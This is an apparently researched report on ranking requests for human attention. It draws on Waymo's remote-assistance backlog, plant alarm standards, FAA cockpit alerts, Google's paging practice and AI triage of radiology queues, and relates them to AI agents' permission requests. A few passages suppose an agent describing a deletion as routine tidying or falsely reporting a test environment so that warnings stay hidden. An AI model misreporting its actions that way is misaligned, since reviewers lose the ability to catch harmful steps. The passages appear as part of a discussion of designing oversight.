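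People had to fetch the rest, some of which had already parked out of the way. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. The corrected numbers make the breakdown look smaller, but the ambulance's delay was just as long. One car stopped in the wrong place can do more harm than fifty at the curb, so a count of stops doesn't measure harm.

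Waymo was at first unwilling to release even these totals. At a January 9 conference before the state commission, its representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances," according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed the number of stops was confidential, then published it voluntarily three weeks later.

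### How the backlog grows

In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. Whether this is enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can handle 120 requests an hour. That is more than enough if each car makes one request an hour, but three requests per car would bring the total to 129.

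Suppose that all 70 assistants are free to answer cars in one city, that each answer takes 30 seconds, and that 200 requests arrive every minute. Apart from the 70, these figures are assumptions, since Waymo has not published the real ones. The assistants clear 140 requests a minute, so the number waiting grows by 60 a minute:

$$\text{waiting after 10 minutes} = (200 - 140) \times 10 = 600$$

$$\text{wait for a new request} = \frac{600}{140} \approx 4.3 \text{ minutes}$$

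In less than five minutes, the queue reaches 280 requests and new ones face a two-minute wait. Delays also continue after the surge. If arrivals fall to 100 a minute after the first ten minutes, the assistants shorten the queue by only 40 requests a minute and need another 15 minutes to empty it.

The queue cannot grow like this for long, because a waiting car does not reach the next intersection and ask again. Even if all 829 cars are waiting at once, each with one open request, the longest wait is about six minutes. Real waits could be longer if assistants needed more than 30 seconds for an unfamiliar scene, or if many were busy with other cities. The traffic jam would also delay cars after they had their answers.

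The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith noticed in images from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three are lined up at an intersection, answering the third car changes nothing until the first has moved. A queue ordered only by arrival time can use an assistant's 30 seconds on a car that can't move yet. Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. In its public accounts, Waymo confirms the backlog but does not describe how it ordered the requests.

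Hiring more people or sending them fewer requests would shorten the queue. The table continues the example on the assumption that 160 of the 200 requests each minute concern dark signals.

| Assumed change | Arriving per minute | Cleared per minute | Waiting after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 140 | 600 |
| 20 more assistants | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| 30 more assistants | 200 | 200 | 0, if requests arrive evenly |
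| News of the outage prevents half the questions about dark signals | 120 | 140 | 0 |

At the hearing, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that the company analyzes demand in detail and can add assistants to match it. But bringing in trained people takes time, and in this example the backlog is serious within five minutes. Adding staff therefore works better for a storm forecast the day before than for a sudden blackout.

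The assumptions can't be replaced with facts because Waymo refuses to publish certain figures. Its representatives would not tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what the ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when the company would have more capacity. They also could not say how many people it had added to handle surges. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argues that such data would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. That may be true, but a city needs the peak request rate and the time per answer to judge whether disabled cars will block its ambulances in the next blackout.

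Markey's office puts more emphasis on Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half of those on duty. Data takes a median of 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a car, compared with 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States. The extra tenth of a second would matter if they steered the cars, but it is negligible compared with waiting several minutes for an assistant to become free.

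### One cause behind many requests

If 829 cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, each crossed between eight and nine on average. A car could ask for confirmation at one intersection after another while hundreds of others did the same. The assistants received each request as a separate question about one intersection, though the same power failure had caused many of them.

The requests still did not all have the same answer. The same power outage affected cars across the area, but whether each car could cross safely depended on the pedestrians, police officers and fire engines around it at that moment. If an assistant had approved all the waiting requests at once, some cars might have driven into the path of a fire engine.

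As a remedy, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives all the cars there a reason to expect dark signals and send fewer requests about them. Each car still has to judge its own intersection. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, similar on a small scale to the protections that industrial plants use against floods of alarms. The company introduced the original confirmation rule during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and Waymo says the rule worked well in smaller outages.

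Marking blackouts on the cars' map seems a better fix than adding staff, but its effect is uncertain because Waymo's filing does not estimate how many requests it will prevent. The information must also stay current. If power returns to one street while the region is still marked as blacked out, the car should follow the green light it detects. Otherwise, a wrong mark on the map could cause errors in every car in the area at once, whereas an assistant's mistake usually affects one car.

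The new alert might have shortened the 55 minutes between the rise in requests and the suspension of service. But Waymo had earlier warnings, since signals had been dark since noon and the company's buildings had lost power by three. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. A similar rule, applied at three o'clock, would have reduced the number of cars on the road before they needed to send requests.

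Waymo told the March hearing that it was also creating a "triage-type" system for ranking operational problems. SFCTA's account gives no details of the ranking. A sensible order would put a car blocking an ambulance first, then the front car in a blocked line, then cars at the curb. A question about a dirty cabin can wait until the next passenger is due. The ranking would have to change with street conditions, because a harmless stop becomes an emergency when a fire engine needs to get past. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments proposed connecting their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, which would supply some of the information needed to update the ranking. Waymo's representative said he could not commit to this at the hearing.

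### A prompt answer that was wrong

Three weeks after the blackout, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received a timely but wrong answer from remote staff. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

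Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No." The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash. Six vehicles broke the law in all. The assistant made the same error as several people on the street, even though the assistant's only task was to look at the bus.

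The software's freedom to reject advice did not help in this case. Markey's office cites it as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions. Those assurances are most credible when the car can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video. The protection is weakest when the car most needs a correct answer. In Austin, the car asked because it could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

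Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether the connection was slow. The assistant made the error in Michigan, so Waymo's practice of accepting Philippine licenses for its overseas staff is unlikely to explain it. An ordinary transmission delay is also an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still extended when the car passed, and a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no reason for the assistant's answer.

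This request had high consequence and almost no urgency. The car had no passenger to delay, and the law required the traffic behind it to wait anyway. A bus picking up children normally leaves within a few minutes, and the question then expires. If nobody had answered, the car would probably have stayed where it was, which was right.

A human answer is more useful when a school bus is parked with its signals off, since the car might otherwise wait behind it indefinitely, but a minute's delay still does little harm. Waymo could therefore require stronger evidence for a "No," which lets the car proceed, than for a "Yes," which keeps it stopped. For example, it could ask a second assistant to confirm a "No," though that would help less if both saw the same poor image.

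The incident came after Waymo changed its software to stop its cars from passing school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal auto safety regulator, the original software in some circumstances let cars that had stopped for a bus set off again before the bus turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. All the affected cars had the update by December.

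On November 9, 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether that remedy was adequate. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

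The NTSB opened its own investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. It later added another Austin incident, from March 25, Talk1370 reported. In early September, its account of the January 12 case was still preliminary and gave no probable cause. The final findings may explain what the assistant saw before answering, which would help show whether the remedy is better images, better training or a car that waits for the bus to leave.

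## Alarm priorities in plants, cockpits and software operations

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo started work on a system for ranking its operational problems. Engineers at oil refineries and chemical plants do most of this work in advance. Before an alarm can sound in the control room, they decide whether it is needed, what the operator should do about it and how it ranks against the others. Aircraft designers and the engineers who run large websites use simpler schemes for the same purpose.

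The main standard for plants is ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for automation engineers, published in 2009. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued its own version, IEC 62682, in 2014, and the ISA committee started its 2016 revision from that text. The second edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers every alarm that reaches an operator through the control system. EEMUA 191, a British guide from an association of industrial equipment users, covers the same subject. Insurers and regulators now accept ISA-18.2 as good engineering practice, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). Their acceptance shows that the method is established but doesn't measure how many accidents it prevents.

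### What qualifies as an alarm

ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to an abnormal condition requiring a timely response. This excludes much of what a control system could announce. According to exida's *Alarm Management*, neither a pump stopping in normal operation nor a message meant for a maintenance technician or manager qualifies. The control system can also log that a tank has passed a set level, or respond automatically, without raising an alarm.

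A team from operations, process control, maintenance and safety checks each existing or proposed alarm against the definition in a review called rationalization. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* gives the screening questions: is the condition abnormal, must the operator act, and does another alarm already indicate the same thing? Without this review, a plant may end up with every alarm its control system offers.

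The team then fills in a record for each alarm that passes. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* puts the work in this order:

1. Check that the alarm is valid.
2. Determine what happens if nobody acts.
3. Record the cause, how the operator can confirm it, and the corrective action.
4. Record the operator's response time.
5. Assign a priority.
6. Assign a class, which ISA describes as a group of alarms with the same administrative requirements.
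7. Set the limit at which the alarm sounds.

An alarm's limit depends on how long a person needs to respond. Suppose a tank fills by 1 percent a minute and overflows at 100 percent. If an operator needs 12 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and close a valve, the alarm must sound by 88 percent. A limit of 70 percent would allow 30 minutes, but the tank might reach that level in normal operation and set off alarms that need no response. An AI agent faces the same trade-off, since the earlier it asks a question, the more likely the question is to prove unnecessary. If the tank could fill in 20 seconds, no limit would give the operator enough time, and the plant would need an automatic valve.

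### Severity and time to respond

The priority combines two of the recorded facts: how bad the outcome would be if nobody responded, and how long the operator has to prevent it. Teams can easily disagree about what counts as severe. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes how the chemical company Solvay dealt with this by matching its alarm priorities to the criteria it already used for corporate risks to people, the environment, assets, quality and productivity.

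The grid below is an invented example with three alarms in it.

| If nobody responds | Under 5 minutes left | 5 to 30 minutes left | Over 30 minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: people could be hurt | **High.** A reactor could rupture in 4 minutes | High | **Medium.** A solvent tank will overflow in 50 minutes |
| Moderate: the unit must shut down | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor: some product is spoiled | **Medium.** A packing line will jam in 2 minutes | Low | Low |

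The reactor comes first. The solvent tank and the packing line are both medium, but for opposite reasons, and an operator who sees only the word "medium" cannot tell them apart. If clearing the packing line takes one minute, the operator can do that and still reach the tank in time, but if it takes an hour, the tank has to come first. A single priority is quick to read, but the operator also needs the severity and the remaining time to choose between two alarms of the same rank.

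The solvent alarm also becomes more urgent the longer it goes unanswered. After 46 minutes, the operator has only 4 left, which puts the alarm in the left-hand column with a high priority. The control system will understate the danger by then if it still shows the priority that engineers assigned months ago.

Priorities are useful only if few alarms have the highest one. Suppose 200 alarms are waiting, one of them is critical, and the operator takes 20 seconds to read each. If 160 alarms, including the critical one, are marked high and the operator reads those in random order, finding the critical one takes 27 minutes on average. If only 10 are marked high, it takes less than 2 minutes on average. Plants can check for this problem by monitoring alarm performance. Honeywell's *De-mystifying Alarm Management Standards* lists performance indicators from ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191.

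### Warning, caution and advisory

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, ranks cockpit alerts by urgency alone. Its original 1977 rule prescribed separate coloured lights. The FAA replaced it because newer systems, which combine text, sound and vibration, were better at alerting crews and helping them decide what to do. FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) contains the current rule, in force since January 2011, with three classes:

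| Class | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | No immediate need | Later, if at all | Any except red or green |

Unlike the plant grid, the caution class separates knowing about a problem from dealing with it. This distinction would be useful for agents too. If an agent needs a manager's signature by five o'clock, and the manager first has to get a contract from a colleague, the agent should tell the manager at noon. The interruption takes a few seconds, and the manager can choose when to do the work.

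The FAA's definitions do not include severity. This is reasonable in a cockpit, where a condition that requires an immediate response is usually dangerous. In an office, ranking by urgency alone would put an expiring eight-dollar discount ahead of a serious decision due tomorrow.

The rule is also meant to keep crews from ignoring alerts. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, and designers must limit other uses of red, amber and yellow so that they don't interfere with alerts. An alert must disappear once the condition that caused it ends. The crew must be able to silence an alert caused by a fault in the alerting system, but the designer has to place the control where nobody will use it by accident or out of habit. A button that approves all of an agent's waiting requests should be similarly hard to press by accident or out of habit.

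The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guide for aircraft makers, recommends that when several alerts occur together, only one should normally sound at a time. A more urgent alert interrupts a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response, and the interrupted alert can sound again if its cause is still present. The most urgent warnings, such as those about wind shear or approaching ground, have their own voice message or tone, so pilots don't have to look at another display to learn what is wrong.

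### Alerts, tickets and logs

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, sort the output of their monitoring software by whether a person must act and how soon. *Introduction*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, defines three kinds of output. An alert means someone must act immediately. A ticket means someone must act, but waiting a few days will do no damage. A log is a record that nobody needs to read unless something else prompts them to.

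An alert calls for synchronous review, and a ticket goes into an asynchronous queue. Agents' reports of finished work belong in a log if the user has nothing to decide. But these categories leave a gap between "immediately" and "in a few days." A supplier's offer that expires in four hours fits the definition of neither an alert nor a ticket, and the FAA's caution class would suit it better.

Google also objects to monitoring that emails people and leaves them to work out whether anything needs doing. It says software should interpret the data and notify people only when they must act. An agent can follow this advice when it reports a failed backup, but not when it asks which of two designs a customer would prefer, because it is asking for the person's interpretation. It can still prepare the question by, for example, setting out the two designs and what each would cost.

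An engineer on call should receive at most two events on average in a shift of 8 to 12 hours, which leaves time to fix each problem, restore normal service and write up what happened. With more, engineers cannot investigate properly or learn from the failures. Google considers it a waste to keep someone on call if there is regularly less than one event per shift.

The limit of two events does not transfer directly to agents, because an event can take hours while an approval may take seconds. A limit on total time would not be enough either. A six-hour limit would allow two three-hour events or 180 two-minute approvals, and testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts caught only about 5 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A team that uses agents would need to limit both the number of interruptions and the time they take.

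Google and the process industries disagree about which problems should reach a person. According to Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a page (an alert sent to an engineer's pager) should concern a new problem and require thought, while software should carry out routine responses. A plant alarm, by contrast, comes with its corrective action already written down. The difference is smaller in practice, since Google also gives its engineers written instructions for emergencies, which it says make repairs about three times faster than improvising.

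Google's own teams have struggled to keep alerts rare. Bigtable, its large-scale storage service, once had a performance target based on the average speed of requests, and the slowest 5 percent pulled the average down. The software emailed engineers when performance neared the limit and paged them when it crossed the limit. Engineers spent so much time sorting the alerts that they often missed the few problems that affected users. The team turned off the email alerts and temporarily moved to an easier target, based on the 75th percentile of response times, while it repaired the underlying faults.

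The change gave the engineers time for the repairs. However, a target at the 75th percentile does not reflect how slow the slowest quarter of requests are, so a fault confined to those requests would no longer page anyone. Google accepted some loss of reliability in the short term. A team that silences an agent's routine questions makes a similar choice and should know which errors it will stop seeing.

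### When one fault sets off many alarms

Engineers set each alarm's priority separately, but many alarms sound at once in an emergency. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists an excessive number of alarms among the failings because it made the operators' response less effective.

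The control system also showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and the displays did not give the operators the necessary overview of the process. Someone had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. Better alarm priorities might have left the operators more time to question the valve reading, although they would not have corrected it. HSE's summary does not establish that the extra time would have prevented the explosion.

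HSE also criticizes the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. This is a weakness of alarms that come with individual instructions, because each instruction is for correcting one deviation, such as a high level or a low flow. An operator who works through the alarms in order of priority may follow every instruction correctly without considering whether to stop the whole unit. Waymo's staff faced a similar problem during the blackout, when answering questions about single intersections could not settle whether the service should continue.

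Even accurate priorities fail when there is too much work for the time available. Suppose five alarms sound together, each allows 10 minutes for a response, and each takes 4 minutes to deal with. Any one of them is manageable. Together they need 20 minutes, so a lone operator can finish two in time and will be late for the other three. In general, if all the alarms start at once and alarm $i$ needs $w_i$ minutes of work before its deadline $d_i$, one operator can meet every deadline only if, for each deadline $D$,

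$$\sum_{i:\,d_i \le D} w_i \le D$$

Each alarm's record lists its response time but not the work created by other alarms arriving at the same time. When the alarms together require more work than the operator can do in time, reordering them can only change which ones they answer late. To avoid late responses, the plant has to reduce the number of alarms, add staff or automate some responses.

### Suppressing and grouping alarms

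Many of the alarms in an alarm flood give the operator no new information. If a power failure stops a pump, the alarms for low flow downstream, falling pressure and rising temperature are all predictable. The control system can use the state of the plant to hold back the alarms that the power failure explains, or group them under a single message.

The FAA's guide recommends inhibiting an alert (preventing it from appearing) when it could dangerously distract the crew, when it gives them unnecessary information, or when the system can combine several resulting alerts into one higher-level alert. How an alert should be handled, including its rank, can depend on the phase of flight. Under a similar rule at Google, the software stops sending alerts about slow responses at a data centre once engineers have redirected all users away from it.

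More elaborate rules have worked less well for Google. It seldom uses rules such as "if a slow database is making the website slow, report the database instead of the website", because engineers keep changing the systems these rules describe. Such rules suit aircraft better, because aircraft designs rarely change and manufacturers test the alerts before approval. Agents' tools and tasks change often, as Google's systems do, so a few simple rules are likely to last longer than a detailed map of causes.

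Suppression also depends on knowing the true state of the plant. At Milford Haven, a suppression rule based on the faulty valve's position would have used the same wrong reading that the operators saw. An agent could create a similar error by reporting that it was working in a test environment when it was connected to the live one. If the review software relied on that report to hide warnings about deletions, the same mistake would both cause a deletion and hide the warning about it. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for single failures that could disable both a system and its alert, and designers of agents could make the same check. In this example, the review software should identify the environment without relying on the agent's report.

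A separate fault may also be hidden among the expected alarms. A leak can lower the pressure in a pipe just as a power failure does, so a rule that hides every low-pressure alarm during a power failure will hide the leak too. Grouping alarms is safer than deleting them because the operator can still open the group and notice a pressure that is falling too fast. The FAA's guide similarly recommends that pilots be able to recall cleared messages if the condition persists, and that the display show clearly when they have inhibited an alert by hand.

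### Requests that nobody listed in advance

A plant has a fixed set of sensors, so engineers can review every alarm before it sounds, but an agent that writes its own commands can produce requests that nobody has seen before. A team can still list the things the commands might affect, such as the customer database, the company's bank account or messages to people outside the company. It can then rate the possible harm to each and decide whether someone could undo it. A new command that touches the customer database gets the database's rating.

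For plants that already have alarms, Rockwell recommends starting by monitoring and assessing the existing system. A company could likewise review a month of its agents' requests to find the most common types. If 300 out of 400 requests fell into six types, the team could write a record for each type and leave the other 100 requests for individual judgement. When a request fits no type, the agent should hold the action until someone has rated the request, provided that waiting is safe.

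Something other than the agent should rate each request's priority. Engineers set the priority of a plant's pressure alarm in advance, but an agent writes its own request and may describe a trivial question as critical, or a deletion as routine tidying. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations from its classifier for a similar reason. The agent may still be the only source for some facts, such as when an offer expires, so the review software should accept these from it and check them where possible.

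The corrective action in an alarm record is harder to specify for an agent's request. An operator who sees a high tank level knows to close the inlet valve, but no one can write down in advance whether to approve a refund. For a refund request, the record can list the information the reviewer needs, such as the customer's order and the refund policy, and who has the authority to decide.

An agent that asks before it acts can usually wait without making anything worse, whereas a tank in a plant keeps filling while its alarm goes unanswered. A team can therefore give most permission requests more time than a plant could allow, and interrupt reviewers only when harm continues while the agent waits.

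## Software that reorders radiologists' reading queues

Engineers can rank a plant's alarms in advance, but nobody knows which scans in a radiologist's queue show an emergency until someone looks at them. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a patient with bleeding in the brain can wait behind a dozen patients with nothing wrong. Computer-aided triage software examines each scan first. When it detects signs of its target condition, such as a brain bleed or a clot in the lungs, it flags the scan and moves it up the reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis.

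Over the past decade, the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 programs that reorder radiologists' reading queues, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Most look for a single condition, and for some of these conditions a few minutes can matter a great deal. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) cites stroke research in which 3.9 percent of patients ended up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began.

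### How long each scan waits

Thompson and colleagues, who work at the FDA, calculate how long patients with the target condition wait with and without the software. Their model needs these inputs:

- **Arrival rate:** how many scans join the list per hour, at random times.
- **Reading time:** how long a radiologist takes per scan on average, which can differ between scans with and without the condition.
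- **Number of radiologists** on duty.
- **Traffic intensity:** the share of the radiologists' time that the arriving scans take up.
- **Prevalence:** the share of scans that show the condition.
- **Sensitivity:** the share of scans with the condition that the software flags.
- **Specificity:** the share of scans without the condition that the software leaves unflagged.
- **Interrupting cases:** the share of scans that a doctor asks the radiologist to read immediately. These go ahead of everything else, and they had little effect on the time saved.

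The model assumes that the radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. In practice, some radiologists prefer to finish the scan in front of them, and Mastrianni and colleagues give formulas for that case. The formulas are simplest with one radiologist and the same average reading time $S$ for all scans. Let $\rho$ be the traffic intensity and $\rho_f$ the share of the radiologist's time that flagged scans take up. Then

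$$W_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{R}{1-\rho_f} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{unflagged}} = \frac{R}{(1-\rho_f)(1-\rho)}$$

Here $R$ is the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the reading in progress. A flagged scan waits for that reading and for any flagged scans ahead of it. An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and for any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it.

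Suppose 5 scans arrive per hour and the radiologist can read 6, so $S$ is 10 minutes and $\rho$ is 5/6. Reading times in the model are exponentially distributed, so a reading in progress will last another 10 minutes on average, however long it has already taken. The radiologist is busy five-sixths of the time, so $R = 5/6 \times 10 \approx 8.3$ minutes. Without flags, $\rho_f$ is zero and scans wait an average of $8.3 \div (1/6) \approx 50$ minutes. If the software flags 10 percent of scans, $\rho_f$ is 1/12. The flagged scans then wait an average of $8.3 \div (11/12) \approx 9.1$ minutes, and the others wait six times as long.

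| Share of scans flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 minutes |
| 10% | 9.1 minutes | 54.5 minutes |
| 25% | 10.5 minutes | 63.2 minutes |
| 50% | 14.3 minutes | 85.7 minutes |
| 90% | 33.3 minutes | 200 minutes |
| All | 50 minutes | – |

The average wait over all scans is 50 minutes in every row. At 10 percent, each flagged scan is read about 41 minutes sooner, while the nine unflagged scans for each flagged one wait 4.5 minutes longer apiece, or about 41 minutes in total. Prioritizing scans only moves waiting time from some patients to others. This is a good tradeoff when the flagged scans are emergencies and the other patients can safely wait five more minutes. The tradeoff gets worse as the software flags more scans, and if it flags all of them, they are read in order of arrival again. Similarly, if AI agents marked every request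 as urgent, their reviewer would be back to handling requests in order of arrival.

The total stays constant only if the software doesn't change how long the radiologist takes. Thompson and colleagues suggest that false flags might slow radiologists down, because they look for something that isn't there. In the example, an extra 30 seconds per scan would raise the average wait from 50 minutes to more than 73, because the radiologist has so little spare time. Adding a second radiologist would cut the average wait to about 2 minutes, leaving almost no delay for the software to reduce.

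### False flags and missed emergencies

Thompson and colleagues took the published accuracy of 82 FDA-cleared programs and found an average sensitivity of 95 percent and specificity of 89 percent. If 10 percent of the scans in the example show an emergency, a program with these rates flags 19.4 percent of all scans:

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.11 = 0.194$$

Slightly more than half of these flags are false. They do little harm here, because flagged scans still wait only about 9.9 minutes. The missed emergencies are worse off. They wait with the unflagged scans for about 60 minutes, which is 10 minutes longer than if the hospital had no software. The average over all emergencies is

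$$0.95 \times 9.9 + 0.05 \times 59.6 \approx 12.4 \text{ minutes}$$

This average is much lower than the original 50 minutes, but nineteen out of twenty patients wait 10 minutes and the twentieth waits an hour. If the software flagged half of all scans, an emergency it missed would wait 86 minutes.

Some patients wait far longer than the average. In the example, 11 percent of scans wait more than two hours even when radiologists read them in order of arrival, and the share is higher for unflagged scans once flagged scans can overtake them. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues simulated a university hospital's workflow and warned of "extremely and dangerously long" reporting times for urgent X-rays that the software misses and moves to the end of the list. A hospital could protect these patients by moving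 any scan to the front once it has waited, say, 90 minutes. But on a busy day, so many scans might reach that limit that they would have to queue at the front.

Making the software more sensitive reduces misses but increases false flags. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated this with one radiologist, 30-minute readings and a traffic intensity of 0.8. The software looked for a blocked artery in the brain, and it saved these patients the most time when it wrongly flagged about one in five scans. At that point, waits rose by less than 15 minutes for patients with a type of brain bleed that the software did not look for. With still more false flags, the artery patients gained less and the bleed patients' extra wait rose to about 50 minutes.

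The ratio of false flags to correct ones is also higher when the condition is rare. If 1 percent of scans show an emergency, the typical program produces more than 11 false flags for each correct one. A radiologist might then start to ignore the flags, as users of coding agents seem to do with permission prompts.

A yes-or-no flag also omits how likely an emergency is. Baruah and Rathore (2026), in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, propose ordering head scans by the estimated probability of a bleed and test this in a simulated queue. A scan with an 8 percent chance of a bleed would then be read before one with a 0.1 percent chance, even if both fell below the threshold for a flag. This works only if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 8 in 100 scans rated at 8 percent show a bleed. A scan that shows a bleed but is wrongly given a very low probability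 would still go to the end of the queue.

### Emergencies that no program looks for

A hospital may have software for some emergencies but not others. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a reading list that included three emergencies: blocked brain arteries, subdural hemorrhage (bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering) and subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding in the space around the brain). The simulated hospital had software for only the first two. Patients with those conditions waited less, but patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage waited significantly longer, even though the simulation ranked their condition as more urgent than subdural hemorrhage.

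The researchers compared two ways to combine the programs. One put all flagged scans at the front of the queue in order of arrival. The other put flagged artery scans ahead of flagged bleed scans, which saved more time for the artery patients and slightly less for those with subdural hemorrhage. The delay for patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage was roughly the same either way, because the two methods differ only in how they order the flagged scans. Some subarachnoid patients moved up, but only when the subdural program flagged their scans by mistake. As that program's false-flag rate rose, subarachnoid patients eventually saved time overall instead of being delayed.

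A test that counted only the two conditions covered by software would have shown a clear success. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes the simulator, Multi-QuCAD, so hospitals and manufacturers can estimate the delays as well as the time saved. Hospital data have not yet confirmed its predictions for several programs used at once.

A company could create the same problem with its agents. If the payments agent can mark a request as urgent and the security agent can't, a warning about a stolen password will wait behind questions about invoices. Any rule for ordering requests therefore has to cover agents that can't mark theirs as urgent.

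### What happened in hospitals

The queueing model predicts that reordering helps most when the list is long. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested this on 11,252 chest scans of patients with suspected lung clots at an academic medical center in Chicago. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first radiologist's report for patients who turned out to have clots, before and after the hospital introduced Aidoc's triage software.

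| | Average before | Average after | Time saved (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes (5.9 to 38.6) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) |

During working hours, a new scan of any type joined the list every 2.2 minutes on average, compared with every 3.2 minutes at other times. Each took about 6.2 minutes to read. With three radiologists on duty, reading would have taken about 95 percent of their time in working hours and 64 percent otherwise. At night, there were often few scans ahead of a flagged one. At its published accuracy, the software would have flagged only about one in 200 scans on the whole list, so moving those scans up delayed other patients very little.

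The researchers' model predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, close to what they observed. But the match depends on the number of radiologists used in the model. Hospital records did not show how many were available at any time, and the department typically had three or four. The published predictions are based on three, and with four the model predicts almost no saving during working hours.

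The study also had no control group. The "after" period ran from about December 2019 to April 2022, so nearly all of it fell during the pandemic, which could have changed both the number of scans and the staffing. The comparison with nights and weekends partly guards against this, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between 22.2 and 2.8 minutes could be partly chance. The researchers had to exclude about a third of the scans because their completion times, which staff had entered by hand, were later than the report times.

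Cody Savage and colleagues found no gain from another Aidoc program in a trial at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which covered nearly 10,000 head scans from 2021, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Scans with bleeding took an average of 149.9 minutes to report with the software and 147.1 minutes without it, according to Enesco's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* With the software, radiologists also reported a bleed in 0.7 percent of scans that had none, compared with 0.2 percent without it.

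Reports took almost two and a half hours, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement, so a short queue doesn't obviously explain the result. The flags may not have changed the order in which radiologists read. *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) describes how software for detecting brain bleeds was introduced at a busy academic practice between 2017 and 2019 in three ways: as an on-screen notification, as a flag on the list, and as a flag that moved the scan up the list. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, neither notifications nor flags alone affected waiting times, but when the software reordered the list, flagged scans waited 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5.

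That difference of 3.4 minutes somewhat overstates the benefit, because moving one scan up also delays the others. Still, the same software had no effect until it reordered the list. Radiologists have to stop and look for the scan when they see an alert, but with a reordered list they just open the next one.

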